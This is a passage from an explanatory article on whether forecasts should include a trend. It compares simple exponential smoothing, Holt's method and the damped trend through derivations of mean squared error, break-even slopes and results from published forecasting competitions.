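The threshold applies to the true drift, which the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose the forecaster includes the drift only when its estimate is larger than its standard error. With normal steps, a known σ and a true drift at the threshold, the part of the MSE that comes from error in the drift is 11% higher under this rule than if the forecaster always estimated the drift or always ignored it. If the true drift is zero, the rule removes only a fifth of the MSE that estimation adds.

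The usual 5% significance test is too strict for deciding whether to include a drift, because it requires the estimate to be at least about two standard errors from zero. With 25 changes and a true drift of 0.3σ, the test would leave out the drift in about two samples out of three, even though a drift of that size is worth estimating.

Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes, uses the daily dollar–euro exchange rate from January 1999 to December 2014 as an example. Across the 4,006 observations, the average daily change is 0.000012, a tenth of its standard error of 0.00012, and the notes omit the drift. They recommend using theory and outside information as well as the sample to decide whether to include drift, because a simulated random walk with no drift will often show what looks like a significant trend. According to the notes, there is no reason to expect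 a long-term trend in an exchange rate in either direction.

When the true drift is zero, including an estimate of it increases the MSE more if the record is short. The estimate multiplies the MSE by 1 + h/n, where h is the forecast horizon and n is the length of the record. For a forecast 250 trading days ahead, this raises the MSE by about 6% with the full exchange-rate record, but doubles it with only the last 250 days.

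### A straight line with noise around it

Many series behave differently from a random walk. A shop that has a bad month in March does not necessarily start April from a lower base. The simplest description of such a series is a fixed straight line plus independent noise:

yₜ = a + bt + εₜ

From here on, σ² is the variance of the noise εₜ. The noise does not accumulate, so the slope can be estimated much more precisely. A least-squares line through n observations estimates it with a standard error of σ√(12/(n(n² − 1))). For 25 observations this is 0.028σ, about a seventh of the corresponding standard error for the random walk.

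Very short series still contain too little information to tell whether a trend is worth including. The six invented observations from the earlier example have a least-squares slope of 0.74 with a standard error of about 0.68.

If the trend line never changed, a forecaster would do best to fit it to the whole record, and the smallest trend worth estimating would shrink towards zero as data accumulated. Forecasters use smoothing because they suspect that old data are out of date. The useful comparison is therefore between simple smoothing and Holt's method when both use constants that discount old data and have run long enough that their starting values no longer matter.

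The observations behind simple smoothing's level have an average age of (1 − α)/α periods, this time counting the latest as zero. On a line with slope b, the level is on average too low by b times that age. The forecast then stays flat while the series moves on by another hb. The total bias, measured as the actual value minus the forecast, is:

b(h + (1 − α)/α)

One period ahead this equals b/α, the lag that can push a fitted α upwards on a series with a trend. The estimation variance comes from squaring the weights on past values and adding up the squares:

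σ²[α² + α²(1 − α)² + α²(1 − α)⁴ + …] = σ²α/(2 − α)

The expected MSE is σ² for the future noise, plus this variance, plus the square of the bias.

### The variance of Holt's forecasts

Holt's method takes more work because the level and trend estimates affect each other. Let uₜ be the estimated level minus the true level, vₜ the estimated trend minus b, and g = αγ. The one-step forecast error is εₜ − uₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁. Putting it into the error-correction equations gives:

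uₜ = (1 − α)(uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁) + αεₜ

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ − g(uₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁) + gεₜ

The slope b cancels out. For smoothing constants between 0 and 1, repeated updating shrinks any starting error towards zero, and the noise averages zero. Holt's forecasts of a straight line are therefore unbiased in the long run, at any horizon and however steep the line is.

That leaves the variance. Let P and Q be the long-run variances of u and v, let C be their long-run covariance, and let W = P + 2C + Q, the variance of u + v. These values are constant from one period to the next. Squaring the first equation and taking averages gives the first line below. Doing the same with the second equation gives the second line, after Q cancels from both sides. Multiplying the two equations together, taking averages and using the second line gives the third.

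P = (1 − α)²W + α²σ²

2(C + Q) = g(W + σ²)

2C = g[(1 + α)σ² − (1 − α)W]

Since W is the sum of P, C and C + Q, these can be solved for W and then for the rest. With D = α(4 − 2α − g), the solutions are:

P = σ²[2α² + g(2 − 3α)] / D

C = σ²g(2α − g) / D

Q = 2σ²g² / D

A forecast h periods ahead is off by u + hv before any future noise, so its estimation variance is P + 2hC + h²Q. Written out in full:

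σ²[2α² + g(2 − 3α) + 2hg(2α − g) + 2h²g²] / [α(4 − 2α − g)]

Radar engineers know this result from the alpha-beta filter, which estimates a target's position and velocity and corrects both after each new measurement. If time is measured in radar scans, the velocity correction is β times the forecast error. In the error-correction form of Holt's method that Gardner tabulates, the trend correction is αγ times the error. The two procedures are the same, with β = αγ = g.

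Lefferts (1981), in *Analytical Investigation of Time Correction in Alpha-Beta Tracking Filters*, gives the variance of a position predicted any time ahead. The report was for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which needed predictions two minutes ahead for air traffic control. Its formula matches the one above term by term when h is the prediction time divided by the time between scans. Setting β to zero leaves α/(2 − α), the variance of simple smoothing. Lefferts also states that the filter is unbiased for a target at constant velocity once start-up errors have died away, and warns that errors are much larger when the target begins to manoeuvre.

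*Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (Serakos, Gray and Youssef, 2008), which covers tracking ballistic missiles, gives the separate expressions for P, C and Q. It splits the error into a part due to measurement noise and a part due to random changes in the target's velocity. On a fixed straight line, only the noise part exists.

### Break-even slopes

With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, g is 0.06. Simple smoothing has an estimation variance of 0.176σ² at every horizon, while Holt's method has 0.317σ² one period ahead and 0.892σ² six periods ahead. Of the six-period variance, 0.246σ² comes from error in the level, 0.259σ² from error in the trend, and 0.388σ² from the covariance between them, since noise pushes both estimates in the same direction.

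The table gives the expected MSE in units of σ², including the future noise. Holt's figures are the same for every slope.

| Horizon | Holt, any slope | Simple, b = 0 | Simple, b = 0.05σ | Simple, b = 0.1σ | Simple, b = 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.317 | 1.176 | 1.204 | 1.288 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.504 | 1.176 | 1.248 | 1.461 | 2.314 |
| 6 | 1.892 | 1.176 | 1.350 | 1.871 | 3.954 |
| 12 | 3.056 | 1.176 | 1.690 | 3.231 | 9.394 |

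At the break-even slope, the squared bias of simple smoothing equals the extra variance of Holt's method. One period ahead, the extra variance is 0.141σ² and the bias is 3.33b, so the break-even slope is b = 0.113σ. Six periods ahead, it is 0.102σ.

For a product that sells about 500 units a month with noise of σ = 50, a slope of 0.113σ is 5.6 units a month, or about 68 units (13.5%) a year. With these constants, simple smoothing would have the lower expected MSE for next month's sales at any slower rate of growth. Many products that a manager would describe as growing grow more slowly than this.

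At b = 0.2σ the trend is clearly worth estimating. Simple smoothing with α = 0.3 has a one-step MSE of 1.621σ², against 1.317σ² for Holt's method. A forecaster who minimised squared errors would have chosen a larger α for a series with this much trend, but retuning closes less than half the gap. Raising α to 0.5 shortens the lag and lowers the MSE to 1.493σ², and the best value, about 0.46, gives 1.488σ². Retuning closes a smaller share of the gap at longer horizons, because no value of α removes the bias caused by the trend continuing after the forecast origin. Six periods ahead the best α is about 0.67, and simple smoothing's MSE is still 3.19σ², against 1.892σ² for Holt's method.

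The break-even slope is more sensitive to γ. Lowering γ from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces Holt's one-step MSE to 1.211σ² and roughly halves the break-even slope, to 0.056σ. In the sales example, Holt would then break even at growth of only 6.7% a year. This is because a smaller γ averages the trend over more data. Holt's trend is about as precise as the slope of a least-squares line through the last 12 observations when γ = 0.2, and through the last 30 when γ = 0.05.

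A forecaster who compares simple smoothing with a badly tuned Holt's method may therefore blame the trend term for errors caused by a poor choice of γ. But a small γ makes errors in the starting values fade more slowly, an effect that the long-run formulas leave out. These errors halve roughly every four periods with γ = 0.2, but only every eleven or twelve with γ = 0.05. At the slower rate, about a quarter of an error in the starting trend would remain after two years of monthly data. The figure of 0.056σ is realistic only for a longer series or a good starting trend.

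Some real trends are too small for Holt's method to reduce the mean squared error, even with a very low γ. In Nau's series, Holt's method slightly increased the in-sample error. The series gains about one unit per period against noise with a standard deviation of roughly 90, a slope of about 0.011σ. If the series is treated as a straight line with noise, with α = 0.3 and Nau's fitted trend constant of 0.008, the break-even slope is about 0.022σ, twice the series' actual slope.

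### The effect of the horizon

Holt's method multiplies the error in its trend estimate by h, but the bias from leaving out the trend also grows with h. Both are smaller one period ahead than at long horizons, so neither a short horizon nor a long one is in general a reason to prefer a flat forecast.

On the fixed line, a longer horizon slightly favours Holt's method. In the table above, at b = 0.1σ, simple smoothing has the lower MSE for horizons of one, three and six periods, and Holt's method does at twelve. At very long horizons only the slope matters, and the break-even point approaches the standard error of Holt's trend, which is 0.085σ with these constants. The break-even point is higher at short horizons because Holt's method also estimates the level less precisely, with a variance of 0.246σ² against 0.176σ² for simple smoothing.

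This pattern depends on the line being fixed. Suppose the slope stays constant but the level takes a random step each period, with a variance of 0.1σ². Holt's method adds part of each step to its trend estimate, and the resulting forecast error grows with the horizon. The steps also make simple smoothing's level less accurate, but that error does not grow with the horizon. Future steps affect both methods equally. The next table shows the break-even slopes, in multiples of σ, with α = 0.3 throughout.

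| Horizon | Fixed line, γ = 0.2 | Fixed line, γ = 0.05 | Wandering level, γ = 0.2 | Wandering level, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.044 | 0.122 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 0.096 | 0.037 | 0.126 | 0.055 |

With a wandering level and γ = 0.2, the break-even slope rises with the horizon instead of falling, and with γ = 0.05 it barely changes. For the pure random walk with an average drift, it did not change. In every column, the choice of γ affects the break-even slope more than the choice between forecasting one period ahead and twelve.

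The horizon affects the size of the errors much more than it affects which method has the smaller ones. Its effect on size depends on the smoothing constants, as *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting* found for the demand processes it studied. It also depends on the series. On the fixed line, Holt's MSE at twelve periods is 2.3 times its one-step MSE. For the same constants, the formula from Svetunkov and Kourentzes gave a ratio of 6.2, because it assumes a series whose level and trend keep changing after the forecast origin.

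A short horizon is a weak reason for leaving out a trend. Even one period ahead, simple smoothing with α = 0.3 lags by more than three periods' growth, so Holt's method is clearly more accurate at that horizon when b = 0.2σ. The flat forecast is favoured when the slope is small compared with the error in estimating it. When the trend changes over time, even a large recent slope may be a poor guide to the next one.

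## Which kinds of series favour a flat forecast

The break-even slopes in the last section apply to a series whose trend never changes. In a real series, the trend may change or stop, the level may jump, or a long rise may reverse as the series returns to its old average. Some of these patterns make Holt's forecasts much worse than flat ones, especially at long horizons, while others make them better.

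### The models behind the two methods

Each method's forecasts have the lowest possible expected squared error when the series follows a particular statistical model. Such models are usually labelled ARIMA(p, d, q), short for autoregressive integrated moving average. Here d is the number of times one must difference the series, replacing each value with its change from the previous one. In the differenced series, p is the number of past values that directly affect the current value, and q is the number of past random shocks that directly affect it.

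Simple smoothing matches ARIMA(0, 1, 1). Each value is the previous level plus an error, yₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + eₜ, and the level then moves by αeₜ. Subtracting the same equation for the period before gives:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ − (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

Known shocks affect only the next change in the series. Every change after that has an expected value of zero, so the best forecast is flat.

Holt's method matches ARIMA(0, 2, 2), in which the slope moves at random as well as the level. Differencing twice gives the change in the change:

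(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) = eₜ − (2 − α − αγ)eₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₂

More than two periods ahead, the right-hand side has an expected value of zero, so expected growth per period is constant and the best forecast is a straight line. With γ = 0, the slope is constant and the model reduces to ARIMA(0, 1, 1) with a fixed drift.

State-space models describe the unseen level and slope directly. Muth's random walk observed with noise is one, with separate random terms for the noise and for the level. By Gardner's account, Ord and colleagues (1997) created a simpler class with a single random term. For simple smoothing, with ℓₜ as the true level, the model is:

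yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

The model for Holt's method adds a slope that changes by αγεₜ each period. In this class of models, the size of the shocks can depend on the level, which ARIMA models don't allow. That suits sales data, where sales of a product selling thousands a month usually vary by more units than sales of one selling dozens. Johnston (2000) objected that the single-error model for simple smoothing is only an estimation procedure. Snyder and colleagues replied that it and the older two-error model are both special cases of a more general one. The dispute doesn't affect the choice between a flat and a sloping forecast, since both models lead to simple smoothing.

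All these results assume that the forecaster has the right model and knows its constants. Neither is likely on a short series, so matching the method to the model does not guarantee the lower error.

### When the level or the slope wanders

If the level takes random steps with no drift, both methods are right on average, but the steps also disturb Holt's trend estimate. When the steps have a tenth of the noise's variance, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the expected MSE one period ahead is 1.37 times the noise variance for simple smoothing and 1.52 times for Holt's method. Twelve periods ahead, it is 2.47 times for simple smoothing and 5.72 times for Holt's method. Lowering γ to 0.05 reduces Holt's twelve-period figure to 3.10, still a quarter higher than the flat forecast's.

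A wandering slope favours Holt's method. The flat forecast is too low while the slope is positive and too high while it is negative, by an amount that grows with each period ahead. If a series follows Holt's model exactly, with the same constants and a one-step error variance of V, and its slope starts at zero, then after 25 periods the slope has a standard deviation of 0.3√V. A flat line drawn from the true level at that point would have an expected MSE of 1.09V one period ahead, against V for Holt's method, and 19.1V twelve periods ahead, against 6.2V. Simple smoothing would do worse than that flat line because its level also lags.

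Two studies suggest that smoothing the trend often gains little over fixing it, which supports a drift rather than a flat forecast. Inder and Snyder, in *Trend stability and structural change*, used 51 non-seasonal series from the 1982 competition and found that holding the growth rate constant made Holt's method only slightly less accurate. *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing* examined the simpler special cases of the damped trend that emerged from fitting, and in most of them the best smoothing constant for the trend was zero.

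### Trends that stop or reverse

When a trend stops, Holt's method overshoots and simple smoothing benefits from having lagged behind. The table shows the errors, in multiples of b, for a noiseless series that has risen by b each period for a long time. At the forecast origin, the rise continues, stops, or turns into an equal fall. Here α = 0.3, and a positive error means the forecast was too low.

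| Horizon | Continues: simple | Continues: Holt | Stops: simple | Stops: Holt | Reverses: simple | Reverses: Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.33 | −1 | 1.33 | −2 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 0 | 2.33 | −3 | −0.67 | −6 |
| 6 | 8.33 | 0 | 2.33 | −6 | −3.67 | −12 |
| 12 | 14.33 | 0 | 2.33 | −12 | −9.67 | −24 |

If the trend has just stopped, Holt's method is still closer one or two periods ahead, because simple smoothing starts from a level that is 2.33b too low. From three periods ahead, the flat forecast is closer, and its error doesn't grow with the horizon.

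The possibility that a trend will stop does not by itself justify a flat forecast. Suppose the trend either stops at the origin or continues throughout the horizon. Going by the errors in the table, simple smoothing has the lower expected squared error twelve periods ahead only if the chance of stopping is above 60%, and three periods ahead only if it is above 89%. Noise would lower these thresholds because it adds more to the error of Holt's method.

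Holt's method adjusts slowly once the trend has stopped. With γ = 0.2, its one-step forecast is too high by b when the trend stops and by 2.1b three observations later, and its trend estimate takes eleven observations to reach zero. Simple smoothing's error shrinks by 30% with each observation, and after two observations its one-step forecast is also better than Holt's.

Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, model a series whose current trend continues each period with probability φ. Otherwise, the series restarts with a new, unrelated slope. The model is therefore a random mixture of ARIMA(0, 2, 2) and ARIMA(0, 1, 1). A trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average. When φ = 0.9, this average is nine periods, and a trend has a 28% chance of lasting another twelve. The best forecast for such a series slopes at first and gradually levels off, so neither a flat line nor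 a straight sloping one is optimal.

### A sudden shift in the level

A jump in the level is a harder case for Holt's method, because the series never had a trend. Such a jump can occur when a shop gains a large customer or a statistical office changes a definition. Suppose a noiseless series stays at 100, then jumps to 110 and remains there. Both methods start at a level of 100 with α = 0.3, and Holt's method starts with a trend of zero and has γ = 0.2. The right forecast after the jump is 110 at every horizon.

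| Observations since the jump | Simple: any horizon | Holt: 1 ahead | Holt: 6 ahead | Holt: 12 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.0 | 103.6 | 106.6 | 110.2 |
| 2 | 105.1 | 106.5 | 111.4 | 117.3 |
| 3 | 106.6 | 108.7 | 114.7 | 121.9 |
| 5 | 108.3 | 111.5 | 117.7 | 125.2 |
| 8 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 117.0 | 122.2 |

Simple smoothing is too low at first and closes 30% of the remaining gap with each observation. Holt's method catches up faster because the false trend pushes its level upwards. Over the first eight forecast origins after the jump, its one-step MSE is 9.5, compared with 12.0 for simple smoothing. But by the thirteenth origin, Holt's method has overshot enough that the two methods' total squared errors are almost equal, at 97 for Holt's method and 96 for simple smoothing.

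Holt's first twelve-period forecast is almost exactly right, by luck, but the next seven are 7 to 15 units too high. Its MSE over the eight origins is 149, while simple smoothing's is still 12.0.

Tuning can reduce this overshoot but can't remove it unless γ is zero. Each error changes the trend by αγ times the error, and the trend is zero both before the jump and long after it, so the one-step errors must add up to zero. The first errors are positive because the forecasts are too low, so later forecasts must be too high by the same total amount. Brown's one-constant version overshoots too. *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* (1974) concludes that it doesn't, which is true after a change of slope but not after a level shift.

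### Series that return to their mean

Some series move away from an average and then return to it. In the simplest model, ARIMA(1, 0, 0), each period's expected distance from the mean is a fraction ρ of the previous period's distance, so the best forecast closes the gap at that rate. A flat forecast made when the series is above its mean is too high, and its error grows with the horizon towards the full gap. Estima's software manual describes this behaviour as "very bad, especially at longer horizons".

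Holt's method can be far worse. If the series is still rising away from its mean, the forecast continues upwards while the series turns back. If the series is already returning, the slope helps for a few periods, but then the forecast passes the mean and keeps going. The table gives the expected MSE for ρ = 0.8, in units of the variance of the series, so always forecasting the mean would give an MSE of 1. Both methods use α = 0.875, the best value for simple smoothing one period ahead, and Holt's method uses γ = 0.2.

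| Horizon | Best possible | Simple | Holt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 1.44 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 7.50 |

Simple smoothing has a lower MSE than Holt's method at every horizon, but by six periods ahead the mean of the series would have a lower MSE still. The high α that suits a forecast one period ahead is too high for a forecast a year ahead, where an α near zero would keep the level close to the mean.

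### Simple smoothing on series it does not match

One period ahead, simple smoothing loses little accuracy on this kind of series. For ρ above 1/3, the best α is (3ρ − 1)/(2ρ), which gives an MSE 8ρ/(1 + ρ)³ times the lowest possible. This ratio peaks at 1.185 when ρ = 0.5 and falls to 1.05 at ρ = 0.9. For ρ between zero and 1/3, the best α is zero, which means forecasting the mean, and the MSE is at most 12.5% above the minimum.

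In 1961 Cox analysed exponentially weighted averages on such series, with and without added noise. Below a certain value of ρ, which is 1/3 when there is no added noise, the average can't predict the local movements of the series at all. Above that value, Cox found that the choice of smoothing constant is not critical. With ρ = 0.8, for example, using α = 0.6 instead of 0.875 raises the one-step MSE by about 6%. Cox also built a modified average that comes close to the lowest possible error, and recommended it mainly for series with a negative ρ, which tend to alternate above and below their mean.

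Gardner calls simple smoothing the most robust forecasting method and supports this with several studies of other models, including Cogger (1973). One of them, Pandit and Wu's *Exponential Smoothing as a Special Case of a Linear Stochastic System* (1974), derives simple smoothing as the limiting case of a broader model of systems with feedback. This limit explains why the method predicts many business and quality-control series well, including IBM's share price.

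Bossons (1966), in *The Effects of Parameter Misspecification and Non-Stationarity*, used a "blowup factor" to measure how a wrong model affects the variance of the forecast errors. The paper considers two mistakes: assuming the wrong number of parameters for a stationary series, and assuming that a series is stationary when its mean moves. According to Gardner, Bossons found that simple smoothing is generally insensitive to such mistakes, especially to wrongly assuming that the series is stationary.

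Choosing a model for each series can also make forecasts less accurate than using simple smoothing for all of them. Gardner describes a simulation by Hyndman (2001) in which every series came from ARIMA(0, 1, 1), the model for simple smoothing. Hyndman fitted that model and two close relatives, each with and without a constant, and used Akaike's criterion to pick one for each series. Wrong selections made the MSE significantly higher than that of simple smoothing, and the problem was worse when the errors were not normally distributed.

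Most of this evidence concerns series with no lasting trend. It shows that a flat forecast can work when the pattern of short-term movement is unknown, but we can learn little from it about forecasting a product whose sales grow by 10% a year.

### Annual data and short histories

Economic series often look like ARIMA(0, 1, 1) when each observation covers a long period, such as a year. Rossana and Seater (1995), in *Temporal Aggregation and Economic Time Series*, found that monthly and quarterly data follow complex processes with slow cycles, while annual data follow extremely simple ones. Cycles lasting much longer than a year in the monthly figures disappeared from the annual ones. Stram and Wei (1986), in *Temporal Aggregation in the ARIMA Process*, had shown that adding up the observations within longer periods can simplify a model. It can even remove all the past shocks from the model,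 which turns a complicated series with one difference into a random walk.

Gardner warns against concluding that the economy itself generates ARIMA(0, 1, 1) series. The series that Rossana and Seater studied were sums or averages of more frequent data, and this aggregation destroyed information about the original process, so the simple model was an artefact of the reporting interval. Gardner thinks much the same can happen with company data, and cites as an example Schnaars (1986), in which simple smoothing was very competitive on annual unit sales.

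The artefact arises, for example, when a monthly series is a pure random walk and an agency publishes only quarterly averages. If the series steps up or down in the last month of a quarter, only a third of the step shows up in that quarter's average, and the rest appears in the next. The quarterly series therefore follows ARIMA(0, 1, 1), with a best α of 1.22. This is above 1 because a rise in one quarter's average usually means that some of the rise is still to come. The monthly series has no noise around its level, so the difference from 1 is due entirely to the averaging.

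Different monthly processes can also produce the same quarterly one. *Some New Evidence on the Timing of Consumption Decisions* found that quarterly consumption data could equally well come from a monthly random walk or a monthly ARIMA(0, 1, 1) process. Simple smoothing may still be a good choice for forecasting the quarterly or annual figures, but its success on annual data is no reason to expect it to do well on the underlying monthly data.

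Muth's proof assumes that the series began infinitely long ago, so it may not hold for short histories. Satchell and Timmermann (1995), in *On the optimality of adaptive expectations*, worked out the best weights for a series with a finite past. Gardner reports that they found exponentially declining weights do well unless the variance of the level's steps is exceptionally small relative to that of the noise. If the ratio of the two variances is 0.1, the best weight on the newest observation is 0.29 after six observations, close to its long-run value of 0.27. If the ratio is 0.0001, the long-run weight is 0.01, but the best weight after 20 observations is still about 0.05. The level of such a series hardly moves, so a plain average is better than smoothing with the long-run constant.

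### Nine thousand simulated series

The simulation by Gardner and Dannenbring (1980) covers the widest range of these patterns. Its 9,000 series had various noise levels and included constant means, constant trends, sudden shifts in the mean, the trend or both, and changes in trend direction. But Gardner's summary, in the commentary edited by Armstrong and Lusk, compares level-only methods only with each other and trend methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether simple smoothing or Holt's method is more accurate.

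The summary suggests how to adapt Holt's method to these patterns. If the level tends to jump, the forecaster can raise α and keep γ low. If the trend is negligible, γ can be close to zero, and if the starting trend is also near zero, Holt's forecasts are almost flat.

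## Shrinking the trend instead of dropping it

A forecaster who doubts a trend can keep part of it. The damped trend, a version of Holt's method with one extra parameter, projects growth that shrinks with each period ahead. Gardner and McKenzie developed it for systems that automatically apply one method to thousands of series, some with strong trends and some with none.

### The damped-trend equations

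The damping parameter φ, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies the previous trend wherever it appears:

Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = γ(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)φTₜ₋₁

ŷₙ₊ₕ = Lₙ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)Tₙ

The error-correction form is shorter:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

Tₜ = φTₜ₋₁ + αγeₜ

Setting φ = 0 removes the trend from both the level equation and the forecast, which leaves simple smoothing, while φ = 1 gives Holt's method. If φ is above 1, the growth accelerates, and Gardner and McKenzie thought this was probably too dangerous for automatic forecasting.

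Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 2 and φ = 0.8. The forecasts rise by 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02 in the first three periods, to 101.6, 102.88 and 103.90. Each increase is four-fifths of the one before. The increases add up to 2 × φ/(1 − φ) = 8, so the forecasts approach 108. The table shows the forecasts from the same level and trend for other values of φ.

| φ | 1 ahead | 3 ahead | 6 ahead | 12 ahead | Limit |
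|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple smoothing) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 101.00 | 101.75 | 101.97 | 102.00 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 101.60 | 103.90 | 105.90 | 107.45 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 101.80 | 104.88 | 108.43 | 112.92 | 118 |
| 0.98 | 101.96 | 105.76 | 111.19 | 121.10 | 198 |
| 1 (Holt) | 102.00 | 106.00 | 112.00 | 124.00 | none |

Lowering φ from 1 to 0.9 changes the one-period-ahead forecast by only 0.2 but the twelve-period-ahead forecast by 11. As with Holt's γ, one-step errors are therefore of little use for choosing the best φ for long forecasts.

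Some software uses different equations. Gardner points out that a widely used state-space version starts damping only at the second period ahead, and sees no statistical reason for the delay. In the example, that version would forecast 102, 103.6 and 104.88, with a limit of 110. Even at φ = 0, it adds one period's trend, so it doesn't reduce to simple smoothing.

### Some bias for less variance

The random walk with drift shows why part of a trend can be better than all or none of it. Let b be the true drift and σ²/n the variance of its estimate, and suppose the forecaster multiplies the estimate by a fraction c before using it. Apart from the future random steps, the mean squared error h periods ahead is:

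h²[(1 − c)²b² + c²σ²/n]

The first term is squared bias, which grows as c falls, and the second is estimation variance, which shrinks. Setting c = 0 gives the flat forecast and c = 1 uses the whole estimate. The lowest total comes at:

c = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

For any nonzero drift, the best fraction c lies strictly between 0 and 1. At the break-even drift, where the flat forecast and the full estimate have equal MSEs, c is one half, and using it halves the part of the MSE that comes from the drift. With 25 changes and a forecast twelve periods ahead, the MSE falls from 17.76σ² to 14.88σ². Like the break-even rule, though, the formula for c depends on the unknown true drift.

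The best c here is the same at every horizon, whereas damping shrinks the trend more at longer horizons. With φ = 0.9, the forecast uses 90% of Holt's growth one period ahead but only 54% over twelve periods. Damping is better suited to a trend that may not last than to a constant trend that is hard to measure.

Damping also limits the effect of noise. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, one extra unit of noise in the last observation raises Holt's twelve-period forecast by 1.02 units. Damping with φ = 0.8 cuts the increase to 0.52, and it never exceeds 0.54 at any horizon.

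### The test on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series from the 1982 competition. They removed seasonal patterns using the competition's own seasonal factors. They then held back the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and forecast them all from a single origin. For both the damped trend and Holt's method, they took the starting level and trend from a regression line and used a grid search to find the constants with the lowest one-step MSE.

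The table gives the MAPE and the median absolute percentage error.

| Horizon | Damped: mean | Holt: mean | Damped: median | Holt: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| All horizons | 16.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

The damped trend was slightly more accurate one period ahead and clearly more accurate a year or more ahead. Its overall advantage was 1.9 percentage points in the mean but only 0.4 in the median, which suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding very large errors on a minority of series. Only monthly series had forecasts beyond eight periods, so the table's rows aren't all based on the same data.

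The Holt figures come from Gardner and McKenzie's own refit. The competition's version had averaged 22.9, partly because the way it worked backwards to starting values often produced negative initial forecasts. If the damped trend were compared with that version, part of its apparent gain would come from better starting values rather than from damping.

On a subset of 111 series, the averages were 16.1 for the damped trend and 18.9 for Holt's method. Most of the yearly series in this subset had strong trends, and the fitting procedure damped only about 20% of them, so the two methods were about equally accurate on yearly data. The procedure damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, which had much more erratic trends, and the damped trend was more accurate on those. Two versions of the damped trend with fewer constants to fit averaged 16.5 and 17.0, still well below Holt's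 method.

This is good evidence that Holt's straight line was too steep for many business and economic series. It is weaker evidence on whether to use a trend at all, because Gardner and McKenzie did not include simple smoothing in the comparison or report post-sample MSEs.

*Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) gives a more direct comparison from a working inventory system. Replacing simple smoothing with the damped trend would cut inventory investment by 7%, or $30 million. If investment stayed the same, the change would instead shorten the delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26. A straight-line trend was worse than the damped one. It consistently overestimated demand and required what Gardner considered ridiculous amounts of stock.

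### Why a trend should fade

The random-coefficient model from the previous section, in which trends restart at random, gives damping a theoretical basis. The current slope survives each period with probability φ and any new slope is zero on average, so the expected slope is φTₙ one period ahead, φ²Tₙ two periods ahead, and so on. Adding these expected slopes to the current level gives exactly the damped-trend forecast.

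The limit of 108 in the example also follows from the model. When φ = 0.8, a trend lasts four more periods on average, and growth of 2 in each period adds 8 to the level of 100.

With this model, *Damped trend exponential smoothing* reverses its authors' earlier view. In 1985 they saw a straight line as the natural forecast and damping as a correction for the distant future, when the line must eventually fail. They now think a fading trend is closer to how real series behave, and that a straight line is an approximation that works for short horizons. If they are right, the usual prediction intervals for the damped trend are too narrow, because the intervals don't account for the chance of a sudden change in slope.

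The two models produce the same kind of forecast, so the damped trend's accuracy can't show which one is correct. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2022) later estimated the new model directly in *Random coefficient state-space model* and found that it beat all the single-method benchmarks on the yearly series of the M3 competition.

### What the fitting procedure chooses

The damped trend method contains simpler methods as special cases, so fitting it is also a way of choosing between them. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted it to the 3,003 M3 series and counted how often each case resulted. They did this twice, estimating the starting level and trend by regression on the first five observations in one run and on all the observations available for fitting in the other.

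| Fitted method | Start from first five (% of series) | Start from all (% of series) |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| Simple smoothing with damped drift | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Other fading trends | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| Holt's method | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Simple smoothing with fixed drift | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Random walk with fixed drift | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Fixed straight line | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.8 | 0.6 |
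| Other flat forecasts | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Gardner and McKenzie had expected the fitting to select simple smoothing often, but it did so for less than 1% of the series. This is not strong evidence against flat forecasts, because the procedure selects simple smoothing only if φ is exactly zero, and even a slight trend somewhere in the data can make a nonzero φ fit better in-sample.

Many of the fitted methods also give almost flat forecasts. In simple smoothing with damped drift, γ is zero and the trend equation becomes Tₜ = φTₜ₋₁, so the starting trend shrinks with each observation. With φ = 0.9 and 60 observations, only 0.2% of it is left at the forecast origin. Gardner (2015) reports that about half of the damped series, or roughly 40% of all the series, have a negligible trend in their forecasts. The article suggests, as a rule of thumb, that simple smoothing is adequate whenever the fitted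 φ is below about 0.5.

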